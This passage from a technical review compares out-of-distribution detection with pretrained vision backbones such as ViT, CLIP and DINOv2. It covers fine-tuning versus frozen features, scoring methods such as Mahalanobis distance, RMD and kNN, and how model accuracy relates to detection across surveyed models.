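Fort and colleagues fine-tuned several other pretrained networks on CIFAR-100 in the same way. The MLP-Mixer cuts images into patches as a ViT does, but has no attention layers or ordinary convolutions. The second of the two convolutional BiT networks is deeper than the first and three times as wide. The table gives each network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 and its AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the outliers.

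| Pretrained backbone | Accuracy | AUROC, MD | AUROC, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 81.7% | 81.2% |
| BiT, ResNet-101, triple width | 91.6% | 90.1% | 83.7% |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 95.3% | 90.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.0% | 95.5% | 91.9% |
| ViT-B/16, stopped early | 88.7% | 93.1% | 88.8% |
| ViT-B/16, DINO (no labels in pretraining) | 89.0% | 88.8% | 81.3% |

The row for the smaller BiT network is the most informative. This network was pretrained on the same labeled ImageNet-21k images as the ViT, yet its AUROC was about the same as that of an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-100 alone. If pretraining on the outlier classes were enough to detect them, this network should have improved too. The overlap might still help some architectures more than others, but it can't fully explain the ViT's gain.

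Accuracy does not explain the differences either. The larger BiT network classified CIFAR-100 slightly better than ViT-B/16 did, but its AUROC was five points lower. Compared with the smaller BiT network, its AUROC was eight points higher on this pair but one point lower when CIFAR-10 was the familiar set.

The Mixer's result suggests that attention isn't essential. Fort and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps patch-based designs such as the ViT and the Mixer more than it helps BiT. However, they did not train a ViT on CIFAR-100 from scratch, so their experiment cannot show how such a design performs without outside data. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), a larger study, compared 56 ResNet-50 and four ViT-B/16 models trained only on ImageNet-1K. The transformers were more accurate than the ResNets but, averaged over 21 detection methods and eight sets of outliers, no better at detecting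 outliers. The two studies suggest that the gain requires both a suitable architecture and a large pretraining set.

DINO is pretrained without human labels, so comparing it with a supervised ViT tests the role of those labels. Because DINO's fine-tuned accuracy was lower than the ordinary ViT's, Fort and colleagues stopped training another ViT early to match it. At matched accuracy, the supervised ViT scored about four points higher than DINO with MD and nearly eight points higher with MSP. But DINO's 88.8% is still some ten points above the best contrastive networks trained on CIFAR-100 alone, so pretraining can give a large gain without human labels.

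The four-point gap may not measure the value of labels alone. Fort and colleagues say their DINO network was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, but *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues, 2023) lists DINO among the models pretrained on ImageNet-1K, which has about a tenth as many images. If that is correct, the supervised ViT was also pretrained on far more images. In the 2023 paper's comparison of frozen ViT-B/16 backbones, DINO did better than supervised pretraining on ImageNet-1K on both CIFAR pairs.

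The largest uncertainty is the content of ImageNet-21k. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) objects that this collection overlaps so much with the test datasets that a high score may partly reflect memorization. In the survey's small test on two digit datasets, with six digits as the familiar classes and the others as outliers, the pretrained ViT did worse than networks trained from scratch. The ViT was pretrained on photographs of objects, so this result fits the overlap explanation, but it could also mean that the features suit digits badly.

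### DNA from unknown bacteria

Fort and colleagues also tested pretraining on genome sequences, where the best AUROC rose from 66% to 77%. This pretraining used no large outside dataset, so the gain is not independent support for large-scale pretraining.

The inputs are DNA sequences 250 letters long. The familiar classes are ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011. The test outliers come from 60 classes discovered after 2016, and the validation outliers come from another 60 discovered between those dates. Fort and colleagues replaced the earlier convolutional network with a BERT-style transformer, which learns by predicting hidden letters in a sequence. They pretrained it on the familiar training sequences without their labels, then fine-tuned it on the ten classes. MD reached 77.5% and MSP 73.5%.

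To improve performance, they also pretrained the network on the unlabeled validation data, which contain both familiar and outlier sequences. The network therefore trained on DNA from the 60 validation outlier classes, but not from the 60 test classes. They then used the validation outliers again to choose which saved version of the network to test.

In later work on the same task, Ren and colleagues found that MD's AUROC peaked at 77.5% early in fine-tuning and fell to 55.9% by the end, while classification kept improving. RMD was steadier and finished at 72.0%, compared with 69.0% for the convolutional network. When outliers aren't used to choose when to stop fine-tuning, the gain shrinks from eleven points to about three, and the change of architecture may account for part of what remains.

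### A few known outliers

In some applications, people have already collected a few examples of the outliers they want to catch. Fort and colleagues tested how much these help. They kept the backbone fixed and trained a linear classifier on its feature vectors, with one output for each of the $K$ familiar classes and one for each outlier class. A new image's score is the total probability of the familiar classes,

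$$s(x)=\sum_{c=1}^{K}p(c\mid x),$$

and a low value marks an outlier. Because the outlier examples are so few, training repeats them to balance the classes. With 50,000 CIFAR-100 images and a single image from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, each outlier appears 500 times, as often as a familiar class has images.

The table shows AUROC on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 for the hybrid network, with and without earlier fine-tuning on CIFAR-100.

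| Known outliers per class | Not fine-tuned | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.7% | 98.7% |
| 10 | 95.7% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 97.7% | 99.7% |

MD had reached 96.2% on the fine-tuned network, and ten outlier images in total removed about two-thirds of the remaining error. However, the test outliers belong to the same ten classes as those images, so this result measures recognition of partly known classes. It doesn't show that the detector would do as well on outliers from other classes.

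CLIP detected outliers better when it was given the names of their classes. Fort and colleagues had CLIP compare each image with a list of class names, then added up the probabilities it gave to the familiar ones. With only the CIFAR-100 names on the list, the detector used CLIP's confidence in them instead, and AUROC was 69.5%. Adding the ten CIFAR-10 names raised it to 94.7%, without any training on either dataset. When the outliers were house numbers, adding the word "number" raised AUROC from 93.1% to 99.7%.

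These experiments show that the features of an unadapted network can separate many familiar images from outliers. Given 100 examples of each outlier class, the linear classifier reached 97.7% on a backbone that had never been trained on CIFAR-100. A distance detector must make the same separation without examples of the outliers.

### Frozen backbones on CIFAR

Ren and colleagues tested how well MD and RMD detect unfamiliar images using a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k, before and after fine-tuning it on the familiar images.

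| Familiar set / outliers | Score | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | MD | 67.2% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | RMD | 79.9% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | MD | 84.9% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | RMD | 89.7% | 98.8% |

RMD recovers 13 points on the frozen network for the harder pair, but the result is still slightly worse than the 81% it gave on a convolutional network trained only on CIFAR-100. In other words, pretraining on 14 million images brought this detector no advantage until somebody fine-tuned the backbone. Two other frozen networks did a little better with RMD, CLIP at 81.8% and BiT at 84.6%. (Ren and colleagues list identical figures for BiT on this pair before and after fine-tuning, so one set is probably a copying error.)

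A pretrained network may record many properties of an image that have nothing to do with the familiar classes. This irrelevant variation obscures outliers under MD, but RMD mostly cancels it. Fine-tuning on the class labels seems to remove it from the features, which would explain why MD gains 27 points from fine-tuning and RMD only 13, and why MD performs better afterward. Fort and colleagues' plots of the feature space are consistent with this explanation. The pretrained ViT already separated sunflowers from turtles, but MD gave the cars clearly higher scores only after fine-tuning.

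More recent frozen backbones have nearly eliminated the need for fine-tuning on this benchmark. Adaloglou and colleagues tested CLIP ViT-G, which has 1.8 billion parameters (ViT-B/16 has 86 million) and was trained on two billion image-text pairs. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, MD reached only 73.1%, but RMD reached 96.3%, equal to Fort and colleagues' best result. RMD still used the CIFAR-100 labels to compute class means, but it required no updates to the network.

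Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, dropped the labels as well. They used a frozen DINOv3-L, a successor to DINOv2, and trained a small diffusion model on its feature vectors for the familiar images. A diffusion model learns to remove noise, and in doing so it estimates the direction in which a vector would become more typical of its training data. If $p$ is the density of the familiar feature vectors, this direction is $g(z)=\nabla_z\log p(z)$. Their detector, ReSCOPED, computes

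$$T(z)=\frac{\lVert g(z)\rVert^2}{-\operatorname{Tr}\,\nabla_z g(z)},$$

which compares the steepness of the log-density at $z$ with its curvature there. For a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, $g(z)=-z$ and the denominator is $d$, so $T(z)=\lVert z\rVert^2/d$. Typical points lie at a distance of about $\sqrt d$ from the center and give a value near 1. Real features need not be Gaussian, so the detector learns the usual values of $T$ from familiar images and flags vectors whose values are rare.

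This reached 94.3% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, within two points of the fine-tuned transformers. Barkley and colleagues conclude that good frozen features can already contain the information needed for near-OOD detection. The comparison with the 2021 results involves a different backbone, larger-scale pretraining and a new score, so it doesn't measure what fine-tuning would add to DINOv3.

### Benchmarks on which fine-tuning loses

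On ImageNet-1K, the larger benchmark, a fine-tuned transformer with MD also looked strong at first. *ViM* (2022) compared many scores on a pretrained ViT-B/16, and MD was one of the two best, along with the new score that the paper proposed. Adaloglou and colleagues then compared fine-tuning with linear probing. They scored most networks by energy, which uses the outputs $o_c$ of the classification layer before the softmax:

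$$E(x)=\log\sum_c e^{o_c}.$$

A higher value means a more familiar image. Energy keeps information about the overall size of the outputs, which the softmax discards.

The table shows their AUROC for three backbones pretrained on ImageNet-21k. ConvNeXt is a recent convolutional design. The CIFAR figures for fine-tuned networks use MD, and all the others use energy.

| Backbone | ImageNet-1K / NINCO, probed | ImageNet-1K / NINCO, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10, probed | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10, fine-tuned |
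|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 95.2% | 91.3% | 89.8% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50 and ViT-B hybrid | 95.9% | 92.9% | 89.2% | 96.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 95.4% | 88.8% | 93.0% | 91.3% |

For both transformers, fine-tuning does clearly better than probing on CIFAR but three or four points worse on NINCO. Adaloglou and colleagues think researchers had overlooked probing because most earlier comparisons used small datasets such as CIFAR. For ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, probing does better on both benchmarks.

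The reversal is hard to interpret because the two benchmarks used different scores. Adaloglou and colleagues used MD only on the fine-tuned CIFAR networks because they considered it too slow for ImageNet. Ren and colleagues had found that MD is the score that benefits most from fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned networks were evaluated with their best score on CIFAR and possibly with a poor one on ImageNet.

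In *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection*, Müller and Hein (2024) compared 27 versions of ViT-B/16, pretrained on ImageNet-21k with different settings, before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K at two learning rates. Fine-tuning improved detection with MD on NINCO for every network. For the version that was best when frozen, AUROC rose from 92.4% to 94.3% and FPR95 fell from 38.6% to 29.4%. When the same fine-tuned network was scored by its largest output before the softmax, a score close to energy, AUROC was only 91.0%. Whether fine-tuning seems to help or hurt this network can therefore depend on the score used.

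Müller and Hein did not test Adaloglou and colleagues' strongest setup, a frozen backbone with a trained linear layer. In that setup, ViT-L still scores slightly higher than the best fine-tuned ViT-B/16 with MD, 95.2% against 94.6%. But the networks differ in size, and none of these studies ran the decisive test, which is to score a fine-tuned ViT-L by MD on NINCO. Without that result, the evidence supports a tie more than a reversal.

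Adaloglou and colleagues' results for CLIP have a similar weakness. On five sets of outliers for ImageNet-1K, probing CLIP ViT-H gave an average AUROC 7.3 points higher than fine-tuning it, but they scored the probed network by energy and the fine-tuned one by MSP. When they applied both scores to the same probed network, the larger ViT-G, MSP did worse than energy by 1.3 points on NINCO and 4.8 on ImageNet-O, so part of the 7.3-point difference probably comes from the score.

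Probing's advantage over fine-tuning also depends on the metric. On NINCO, probing CLIP ViT-L gave a higher AUROC than fine-tuning (86.3% vs. 84.3%), but it wrongly accepted more of the outliers (67% vs. 57%) at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, a measure called FPR95. For ViT-H, the two methods' FPR95 values were within 0.1 points of each other. NINCO is the cleanest of the five sets, whereas about 60% of the Places images in this benchmark belong to classes that overlap with ImageNet's, according to a check by Bitterwolf and colleagues.

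In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoided mismatched scores by using kNN throughout. They first trained only the linear layer for three passes to keep the process stable, then fine-tuned DINOv2 for 40 passes through ImageNet-1K. Accuracy rose from 81.7% to 86.0%. The table shows FPR95 on the four main sets of outliers.

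| Outliers | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (mostly plants) | 3.0% | 5.7% |
| Places | 42.8% | 43.3% |
| SUN (scenes) | 36.0% | 36.4% |
| Textures | 35.3% | 28.0% |
| Average | 29.3% | 28.3% |

Fine-tuning brought no overall benefit to detection here and did little harm. Zhao and colleagues emphasize that it made detection worse on three of the four sets, but the losses on Places and SUN are only half a point, and the large gain on textures leaves the average slightly better. Average AUROC fell by less than half a point.

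### Possible reasons for the difference

One explanation is that fine-tuning causes forgetting. It trains the network to separate the familiar classes, so the network may discard features that would have distinguished outliers from them. Winkens and colleagues had identified the same weakness in ordinary supervised training. Zhao and colleagues attribute their losses to forgetting, and Adaloglou and colleagues mention it as a risk. The risk would be greater for a backbone that has rich features to lose. The frozen ViT of 2021 separated CIFAR images poorly under MD, which left fine-tuning much room to improve the results.

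The pretraining data may also already include the familiar classes. A backbone with supervised pretraining on ImageNet-21k has learned to separate all 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes before fine-tuning starts. CIFAR images differ more from its pretraining data because they are tiny and look blurred when enlarged to the size a ViT needs. Fine-tuning would then improve the features more on CIFAR than on ImageNet. That fits the ViT results in Adaloglou and colleagues' comparison, but it cannot explain why DINOv2, which was pretrained without labels, gained so little from fine-tuning.

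Zhao and colleagues offer the number of familiar classes as another reason. A network that learns 1,000 classes at once needs complicated boundaries, and improving one group of classes can disturb the features of another. To reduce this interference, they made several copies of the last transformer block, trained each on a group of related classes, and used a small routing layer to pick the copy for each image. Average FPR95 fell from 29.3% to 22.6%. It fell to 17.0% when they also trained on blends of two images and adjusted the strength of the blend to how well the network already recognized each class.

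Blending alone was harmful unless the growth in feature-vector length was restrained. Without that restraint, the adjusted blending raised FPR95 to 30.4%. These experiments show that training on the familiar images can considerably improve a strong frozen backbone, but that the ordinary training recipe does not. They don't establish that interference between classes is the cause, because the extra copies also add capacity.

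The settings of ordinary fine-tuning also matter. Müller and Hein examined weight decay, a training penalty that keeps a network's weights small. Before fine-tuning, FPR95 on NINCO ranged from 39% to 67% for networks pretrained with the stronger of two penalties, and from 56% to 87% with the weaker one. They suggest that strong weight decay organizes the features in a way that suits MD, and that a low learning rate in fine-tuning preserves this organization. The effect of a higher learning rate can depend on the kind of outlier. For the checkpoint with the highest pretraining accuracy, tripling the learning rate raised FPR95 only from 32% to 34% on NINCO, but from 0% to 48% on simple synthetic images, which should be easy to detect.

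CLIP networks fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, by contrast, often had an FPR95 above 90% with MD, and using the largest output before the softmax as the score worked better. Müller and Hein point out that CLIP learns by comparing the directions of vectors, which may arrange the features in a way that doesn't suit MD.

If the forgetting explanation is right, adaptation should be safer when it leaves the backbone unchanged. Ming and Li (2023), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?*, tested two such methods on CLIP. Prompt learning replaces the words placed before a class name, such as "a photo of a", with trainable vectors. Adaptors combine CLIP's text features with the features of a few labeled images. Both keep the image and text encoders frozen. The detector measures the cosine similarity between an image and each class description, applies a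 softmax with a suitable temperature, and takes the largest value.

Ming and Li adapted CLIP with 16 training images per class from Caltech-101, a dataset of varied everyday objects, and tested it on four sets of plainly different outliers. Average FPR95 fell from 15.3% for unadapted CLIP to 5.0% with the best prompt method and 6.2% with an adaptor that needs no training. On narrower familiar sets, such as pets or cars, CLIP detected outliers almost perfectly without adaptation.

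Prompt learning shifted the angles between images and class descriptions by only a few degrees, bringing familiar images closer to their nearest description and moving outliers farther from theirs. These small changes improved both classification and detection, which fits the idea that the pretrained features are worth preserving. The choice of score again mattered. MD on CLIP's image features averaged an FPR95 of 46% in this setting, partly because 16 images per class are too few to estimate a covariance matrix for vectors with hundreds of dimensions.

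## Surveys of frozen pretrained models

Researchers have run the same scores on dozens of public models, without fine-tuning them, and looked for what the best detectors have in common. They most often examine ID accuracy, the share of familiar images that a model classifies correctly. If accuracy predicted detection performance, a user could choose a backbone without testing it on any outliers. The surveys disagree on whether it does, partly because they cover different models and use different scores.

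Some models in these surveys are public classifiers already trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. Their features partly reflect training on the familiar classes, even though the surveys keep their weights frozen.

### What a correlation across models can show

A typical survey plots each model's AUROC against its accuracy and fits a straight line to the points. The usual measure of fit is $R^2$, the share of the variation in AUROC that the line accounts for. It is 1 if every model lies on the line and 0 if the line does not help predict AUROC.

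A high $R^2$ doesn't explain why some models are better. Larger public models have usually also been trained for longer and on more images, and size, training length or data could each raise both accuracy and AUROC. Models from one family also share data and training methods, so 25 models provide fewer than 25 independent tests.

A low $R^2$ can also mislead, by masking a strong relationship within each model family. Suppose three models of family A have accuracies of 70, 75 and 80% and AUROCs of 80, 85 and 90%, while three models of family B have accuracies of 80, 85 and 90% and AUROCs of 75, 80 and 85%. Within each family, AUROC rises one point for each point of accuracy, so $R^2$ is 1. For all six models together, $R^2$ is about 0.02, because family B's AUROC is 15 points lower at any given accuracy.

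Surveys are therefore most useful for predicting results within one kind of model and for finding counterexamples. They provide stronger evidence about causes when they include matched pairs, such as the same architecture with and without a particular kind of pretraining.

### Accuracy as a predictor

Adaloglou and colleagues compared 25 frozen backbones with between 22 million and 1.8 billion parameters, scoring each image with kNN at $k=1$ (1-NN). Some backbones were trained on ImageNet with labels and others on ImageNet without labels. The rest were CLIP models trained on 400 million or two billion image-text pairs.

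Among the CLIP models, $R^2$ between accuracy and AUROC was at least 0.92 on all four benchmarks, which were the two CIFAR pairs, ImageNet-1K against NINCO, and ImageNet-1K against ImageNet-O. The relation held across ViTs, ConvNeXts and ResNets. On the CIFAR pairs, $R^2$ was 0.95 for CLIP and 0.82 for backbones pretrained on ImageNet.

These correlations are high, but accuracy and the detection score are closely related by construction. Adaloglou and colleagues measured accuracy by a vote among the 20 nearest training images, so both depend on how well an image matches its nearest neighbors in the same feature space. The correlation might be weaker with a trained classifier or a different distance score.

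The CLIP models also differ greatly in size. When Adaloglou and colleagues compared only ViT-B/16 backbones, the ranking differed between the two CIFAR pairs. They believe a network this small cannot take full advantage of two billion image-text pairs. The strong correlation among CLIP models could therefore reflect either scale or better representations.

A much larger survey, *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (Galil, 2023), compared 525 public ImageNet-1K classifiers on outliers of graded difficulty. It also found that more accurate classifiers tended to detect outliers better, as did those whose confidence better separated their correct answers from their mistakes. A subset of ViTs did better than every other model. Knowledge distillation, which trains a network to imitate the outputs of another, consistently improved detection.

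The outliers in that survey came from ImageNet-21k, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found familiar objects in about 38% of the images they checked. Such errors tend to lower the scores of accurate classifiers, which recognize the familiar object and accept an image that the benchmark counts as an outlier. The contamination therefore more likely weakened the correlation than produced it.

### ImageNet-21k pretraining helps more than accuracy predicts

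Bitterwolf and colleagues tested 26 ImageNet-1K classifiers on NINCO with eleven scores. Twelve of the classifiers were trained only on ImageNet-1K, nine were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and five had other kinds of pretraining. A detector's error here is its FPR95, computed separately for each of NINCO's 64 classes and then averaged.

With MSP, this error fell roughly linearly as accuracy rose. When each model used its best score, nearly always one that uses the feature vector, this relation disappeared. The models without pretraining all performed about equally well regardless of accuracy, and most of those pretrained on ImageNet-21k did much better.

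The survey includes several architectures both with and without ImageNet-21k pretraining. The table shows accuracy and average error, in percent, first without it and then with it.

| Architecture | Accuracy | Error, MSP | Error, RMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 81.1 → 86.0 | 69.5 → 51.9 | 57.1 → 31.2 |
| BiT | 78.0 → 82.3 | 78.8 → 67.8 | 64.1 → 45.1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 84.4 → 86.3 | 64.7 → 47.2 | 60.6 → 42.4 |
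| DeiT3-B | 85.1 → 86.7 | 67.3 → 61.8 | 59.4 → 48.8 |
| Swin V2-B | 84.6 → 86.3 | 69.9 → 51.1 | 60.0 → 53.8 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 85.1 → 85.6 | 65.3 → 50.7 | 54.9 → 51.6 |

RMD error falls in every pair, by 3 to 26 points. BiT most clearly improves by more than accuracy predicts. Eight of the twelve networks without pretraining are more accurate than the pretrained BiT, but the lowest RMD error among the twelve is 54.6%, nearly ten points higher than BiT's. The pretrained ViT-B's results show that the gain comes from the features. Its MSP error is higher than ConvNeXt-B's, but with MD its error falls to 27.5%, the lowest in the survey.

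### More data and higher accuracy, but worse detection

The same survey includes five ViT-B classifiers that take images of the same size and differ mainly in pretraining. Two of the CLIP models had additional supervised training on 12,000 ImageNet classes, and all five classifiers were fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K.

| Pretraining | Accuracy | Error, MD | Error, RMD | Error, best of eleven scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
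| ImageNet-21k labels | 86.0% | 27.5% | 31.2% | 27.5% |
| CLIP, 400 million pairs | 86.2% | 55.7% | 53.7% | 53.7% |
| CLIP, 2 billion pairs | 86.6% | 52.7% | 50.5% | 49.1% |
| CLIP, 400 million pairs, then 12,000 classes | 87.0% | 57.7% | 48.4% | 39.1% |
| CLIP, 2 billion pairs, then 12,000 classes | 87.2% | 52.6% | 47.3% | 40.1% |

The least accurate of the five models is by far the best detector, and it was pretrained on the fewest images. Among the four CLIP models, however, RMD's error falls steadily as accuracy rises. As in the invented example of two families, accuracy helps predict detection performance within the CLIP group but not when comparing a CLIP model with one from another group.

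EfficientNet-B7 is an even stronger counterexample. One version was trained only on ImageNet-1K, while the other also learned from JFT, a collection of 300 million images, using labels that another network had produced. The additional data raised accuracy from 84.9% to 86.8% and slightly improved detection with MSP, but the error rose from 54.6% to 68.7% with RMD and from 68.1% to 87.4% with MD.

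These comparisons show that more pretraining images do not always produce better features for distance-based detection. ImageNet-21k may be so effective because of its detailed human labels or because many of its classes are related to NINCO's animals and plants, and the comparisons do not separate these explanations.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested two CLIP models without training them on ImageNet, using class names as text prompts. The larger one had an error of 67.1%, which is better than nine of the twelve ImageNet-1K-only networks when they use MSP, but worse than all twelve when each uses its best score. This dependence on the score may help explain why CLIP looked so strong in Galil's survey, where the best CLIP model used this way beat 96% of the other models. CLIP's apparent strength also depends on the outliers.

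### The dispute over accuracy

Janiak and colleagues conclude that accuracy does not reliably predict detection performance. They tested ten detection scores on 21 transformers, most of them fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, and found that models with much higher accuracy were often no better at detection. For example, the large DeiT3 had 85.7% accuracy and a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k had 78.5%, but their FPR95 values with RMD on NINCO were nearly the same, at 40.5% and 42.5%.

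In their results, accuracy still predicts detection performance somewhat, to a degree that depends on the score. A straight line fitted to the 21 NINCO results in their appendix gives an $R^2$ between accuracy and FPR95 of about 0.47 for kNN, 0.23 for RMD, 0.20 for MD and 0.07 for MSP. The relation is strongest for kNN, the type of score that Adaloglou and colleagues used. These values are rough because there are so few models, and dropping the three least accurate models doubles the $R^2$ for MD.

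The accuracy figures themselves may add to the scatter. Bitterwolf and colleagues report 84.5% and Janiak and colleagues report 78.5% for what appears to be the same public ViT-B. The gap could come from how the two groups prepared the images or which classifier they used.

The relation is much clearer within a family of models. For the small, base and large versions of the ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, accuracy in the same appendix rises from 75.8% to 78.5% to 83.6%, and RMD's FPR95 on NINCO falls from 51.2% to 42.5% to 27.2%. The large DeiT3 is more accurate than all three but does much worse at detection than the large ViT. The CLIP correlation and the skeptical conclusion are therefore compatible, because the first is based mostly on models within one family and the second on models from several.

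*One Model, Many Behaviors* examined how accuracy relates to detection across 56 ResNet-50 networks that were trained on the same images and differed only in their training recipe. Average AUROC rose with accuracy from networks trained to resist adversarial attacks up to those trained with the standard recipe. It then fell slightly for recipes that raise accuracy further through strong regularization, such as blending pairs of training images. Accuracy is therefore more useful for rejecting poor networks than for choosing among good ones.

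Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, studied which score suits which model. They trained small convolutional networks from scratch and fine-tuned ViTs on four small image datasets, then compared 22 scores on near, intermediate and far outliers. On the convolutional networks, scores computed from the classifier's outputs did best on near outliers, while scores based on feature geometry were more competitive on more distant ones. On the ViTs, the leading scores mostly measured the part of a feature vector that the main directions of the ID data cannot reconstruct.

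They also measured how compact and evenly spaced the classes were in each model's feature space. Models with similar geometry tended to rank the 22 scores in a similar order, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70 in the four groups of models. The correlations were still between 0.32 and 0.59 after they controlled for performance on the familiar data, so geometry helps predict which score will work beyond what accuracy alone can predict.

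So far, knowing a model's geometry has had limited practical use for choosing detection scores on large pretrained models. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a predictor that uses a model's geometry to recommend a shortlist of scores. It transferred well from one type of small convolutional network to another. But on 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned ViTs, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well. On self-supervised backbones with a trained linear layer, the predictor failed for far outliers.

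### How the score changes the ranking

The largest model in the survey by Adaloglou and colleagues, CLIP ViT-G, shows how much a result can depend on the score used. The table gives its AUROC in percent with the network frozen. The last row gives CLIP's text-prompt score for comparison.

| Score | Needs from the ID data | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K / ImageNet-O | ImageNet-1K / NINCO |
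|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD with k-means clusters | Images | 72.8 | 89.5 | 87.6 | 80.7 |
| 1-NN | Images | 87.6 | 98.2 | 88.0 | 84.0 |
| MD | Images and labels | 73.1 | 91.1 | 88.1 | 81.5 |
| RMD | Images and labels | 96.3 | 98.8 | 92.4 | 89.3 |
| Text prompts | Class names | 94.2 | 97.3 | 88.1 | 83.4 |

MD does about as well with automatic clusters as with labels. RMD benefits greatly from labels, beating 1-NN by nearly nine points on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 and by about five on NINCO. A survey that used only MD would have rated this model as mediocre, and one that used only 1-NN would have considerably underestimated how well its features can detect unfamiliar images.

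RMD requires training images to be grouped into classes, but people don't have to label them. Adaloglou and colleagues also assigned each training image to the class name it matched best in CLIP, trained a linear layer on these automatic labels, and then applied RMD. This reached 97.1% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, slightly better than RMD with the true labels on the original features.

The choice of score can also reverse the ranking of backbones. The table shows FPR95 on NINCO for four models, none fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, from the survey by Janiak and colleagues. EVA-02 and BEiT v2 both use masked-image pretraining, and two of the four models were then trained on ImageNet-21k labels.

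| Backbone | kNN | MD | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 54.7% | 42.4% | 57.7% |
| EVA-02 | 63.2% | 69.1% | 51.5% |
| EVA-02, then ImageNet-21k labels | 56.5% | 63.8% | 39.3% |
| BEiT v2, then ImageNet-21k labels | 44.3% | 47.5% | 33.9% |

Of the four models, DINOv2 performs best with Mahalanobis distance (MD) and worst with relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD). This reversal depends on how each model arranges its features. Training EVA-02 on ImageNet-21k labels improved its results by 12 points with RMD and by 5 to 7 points with the other two scores.

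The ViT-B that did best in the survey by Bitterwolf and colleagues is another example. Its average error on NINCO was 27.5% with MD and 62.7% with kNN. It would have looked unremarkable in a survey that used only kNN. Claims that one backbone is better than another therefore need to specify the score, and should preferably hold for more than one score.

### DINOv2 compared with CLIP

Zhao and colleagues compared six frozen ViT-B models: DINO, DINOv2, the masked-image model MAE, and three CLIP-style models. ImageNet-1K was the familiar set. They used kNN for DINO, DINOv2 and MAE. For each CLIP-style model, they reported the best result among kNN, MSP, energy and the largest classifier output, which gives these models a small advantage.

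DINOv2 did best by a wide margin. Its average FPR95 on the four main sets of outliers was 29.3%, compared with 54.2% for SigLIP, a CLIP-style model with a different loss. The difficulty of the outliers does not fully explain SigLIP's poor result, since kNN on a network trained only on ImageNet-1K labels had 38.0%. On ImageNet-O and NINCO, which contain outliers more similar to the familiar classes, Zhao and colleagues report an average of 8.9% for DINOv2 and 77.2% for SigLIP.

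The 8.9% figure is hard to accept. It is an average of two values, so neither can exceed 17.8%, but Janiak and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 54.7% on NINCO with kNN and a DINOv2 model of the same size. It would also be strange for DINOv2 to do three times better on these two sets than on the four easier ones. Differences in image preparation or in the number of neighbors seem unlikely to explain such a gap, so the result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

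Zhao and colleagues attribute DINOv2's advantage to the models' different training objectives. Captions describe whole images, and one such as "a small brown bird" fits many species, so CLIP's training does little to preserve the details that distinguish them. DINOv2 has to reconstruct information about hidden patches, which encourages it to encode local detail, and its self-distillation task makes the features of different images easier to tell apart. In the paper's plots, DINOv2 separates closely related ImageNet classes more clearly than CLIP does.

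A second experiment supports the claim about fine detail without relying on the doubtful figure. Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 random classes from OpenImages, a large photograph collection, as the familiar set. They drew one set of outliers from another 1,000 random classes and the other from classes closely related to the familiar ones.

| Detector | FPR95, random classes | FPR95, related classes |
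|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with kNN | 8.2% | 17.2% |
| Best CLIP method | 9.9% | 29.9% |
| ImageNet-1K network with kNN | 15.0% | 33.2% |

DINOv2 and CLIP perform almost equally on random classes, but CLIP trails by almost 13 points on related ones. This would fit with CLIP's features lacking fine detail, but some of the gap could come from the text prompts or the scoring method instead. The best CLIP method here compares images with text prompts, and the experiment includes no kNN result for CLIP.

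The two models also differ in their training images, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the training task from that of the data. A cleaner test would use both methods to train networks of the same size on the same images, then apply the same distance score to each.

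## Comparisons across model size and amount of pretraining data

"Scale" can mean the number of parameters in a network or the number of training images. Surveys of public models rarely separate the two, so either could explain, for example, the close link between accuracy and detection among CLIP models.

In the CLIP results of Adaloglou and colleagues, the effects of model size and amount of pretraining data are mixed together. The table gives their linear-probing results with the energy score, using ImageNet-1K as the familiar dataset and NINCO as the unfamiliar one.

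| CLIP backbone | Parameters | Image-text pairs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86 million | 400 million | 79.2% |
| ViT-L | 303 million | 400 million | 86.3% |
| ViT-H | 631 million | 2 billion | 89.8% |
| ViT-G | 1.8 billion | 2 billion | 90.4% |

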